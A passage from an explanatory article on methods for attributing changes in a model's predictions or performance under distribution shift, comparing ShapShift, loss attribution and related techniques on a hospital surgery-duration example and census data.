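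For an ensemble of trees, ShapShift analyzes one tree at a time and adds a player for changes in the ensemble's average prediction within each leaf, which that tree doesn't capture. Suppose the average for older heart patients also rises from 200 to 210 minutes because of features in other trees. The total increase is then 21 minutes, of which 8.8 come from the growth in heart surgery, 10.3 come from the older heart patients and 1.9 are unexplained. The method repeats this for every tree and keeps the one with the smallest unexplained part. For other kinds of model, it grows a new tree designed to keep that part small.

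Bewley and colleagues tested ShapShift on 250 differences between states and years in US census data, using trees with eight leaves. For every type of model, the method left less than 6% of the change unexplained on average. The unexplained share depends heavily on how the substitute tree is designed. For a neural network that predicts diabetes, an ordinary substitute with ten leaves left 73% unexplained, while one grown for the purpose left 8.1%.

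A small unexplained part is weaker evidence than it appears, because a rise in predictions within one leaf can cancel a fall within another. Choosing the best of 100 trees favors trees where this happens, which may partly explain why larger ensembles had smaller unexplained parts. The researchers also report a median correlation above 0.998 between the attributions and the effect of reweighting the data to match one probability at a time. For a single tree, that effect is exactly the player's contribution when it is added first, so a high correlation was likely from the start.

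### When the answers differ from loss attribution

The table shows how much the methods' results can differ for three changes at the hospital. The results are for an additive model that was accurate before the change and adds two minutes to the predicted length of the operation for each year of age. They were calculated with independent features and background data from the old period. The results for Zhang and colleagues' method also depend on a graph in which procedure and recorded age affect the length of the operation.

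| Method | Ablations become faster | Recorded ages are 10 years too high | Patients really are 10 years older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss attribution | Ablation feature rises most | Age rises by 400 | Age falls by 400, base value rises by 400 |
| Explanation shift | No change | Age stands out | Age stands out |
| Zhang and colleagues | All due to the link between procedure and length | 400 due to the link between age and length | No change |
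| Explanatory Performance Estimation | No change | 400 due to age | 400 due to age |
| ShapShift | No change | 20 minutes due to age groups | 20 minutes due to age groups |

When ablations become faster, only the two methods with new labels respond. Loss attribution identifies an input that now makes the model's predictions worse, while the method of Zhang and colleagues identifies the relationship that changed. In the second case, where age is recorded incorrectly, their method also attributes the change in performance to a relationship, although age affects surgery just as it did before. A graph with separate nodes for true and recorded age could represent the recording error, but the hospital has no data on true age.

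When patients really are older, the loss attribution of age falls because knowing a patient's age now corrects a larger initial error. ShapShift's attribution is also correct, since the average forecast did rise by 20 minutes, but it does not show whether the rise was a mistake. Once labels arrive, ShapShift could explain the change in average loss, because it works on the average of any number computed for each example. If ablations have become faster, most of the increase in loss would fall into the unexplained part, because ablation patients are as common as before and only their errors have grown.

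Without labels, no calculation can distinguish the last two columns, because the inputs and predictions are the same in both. Comparing a few recorded ages with the patients' dates of birth would show which column applies.
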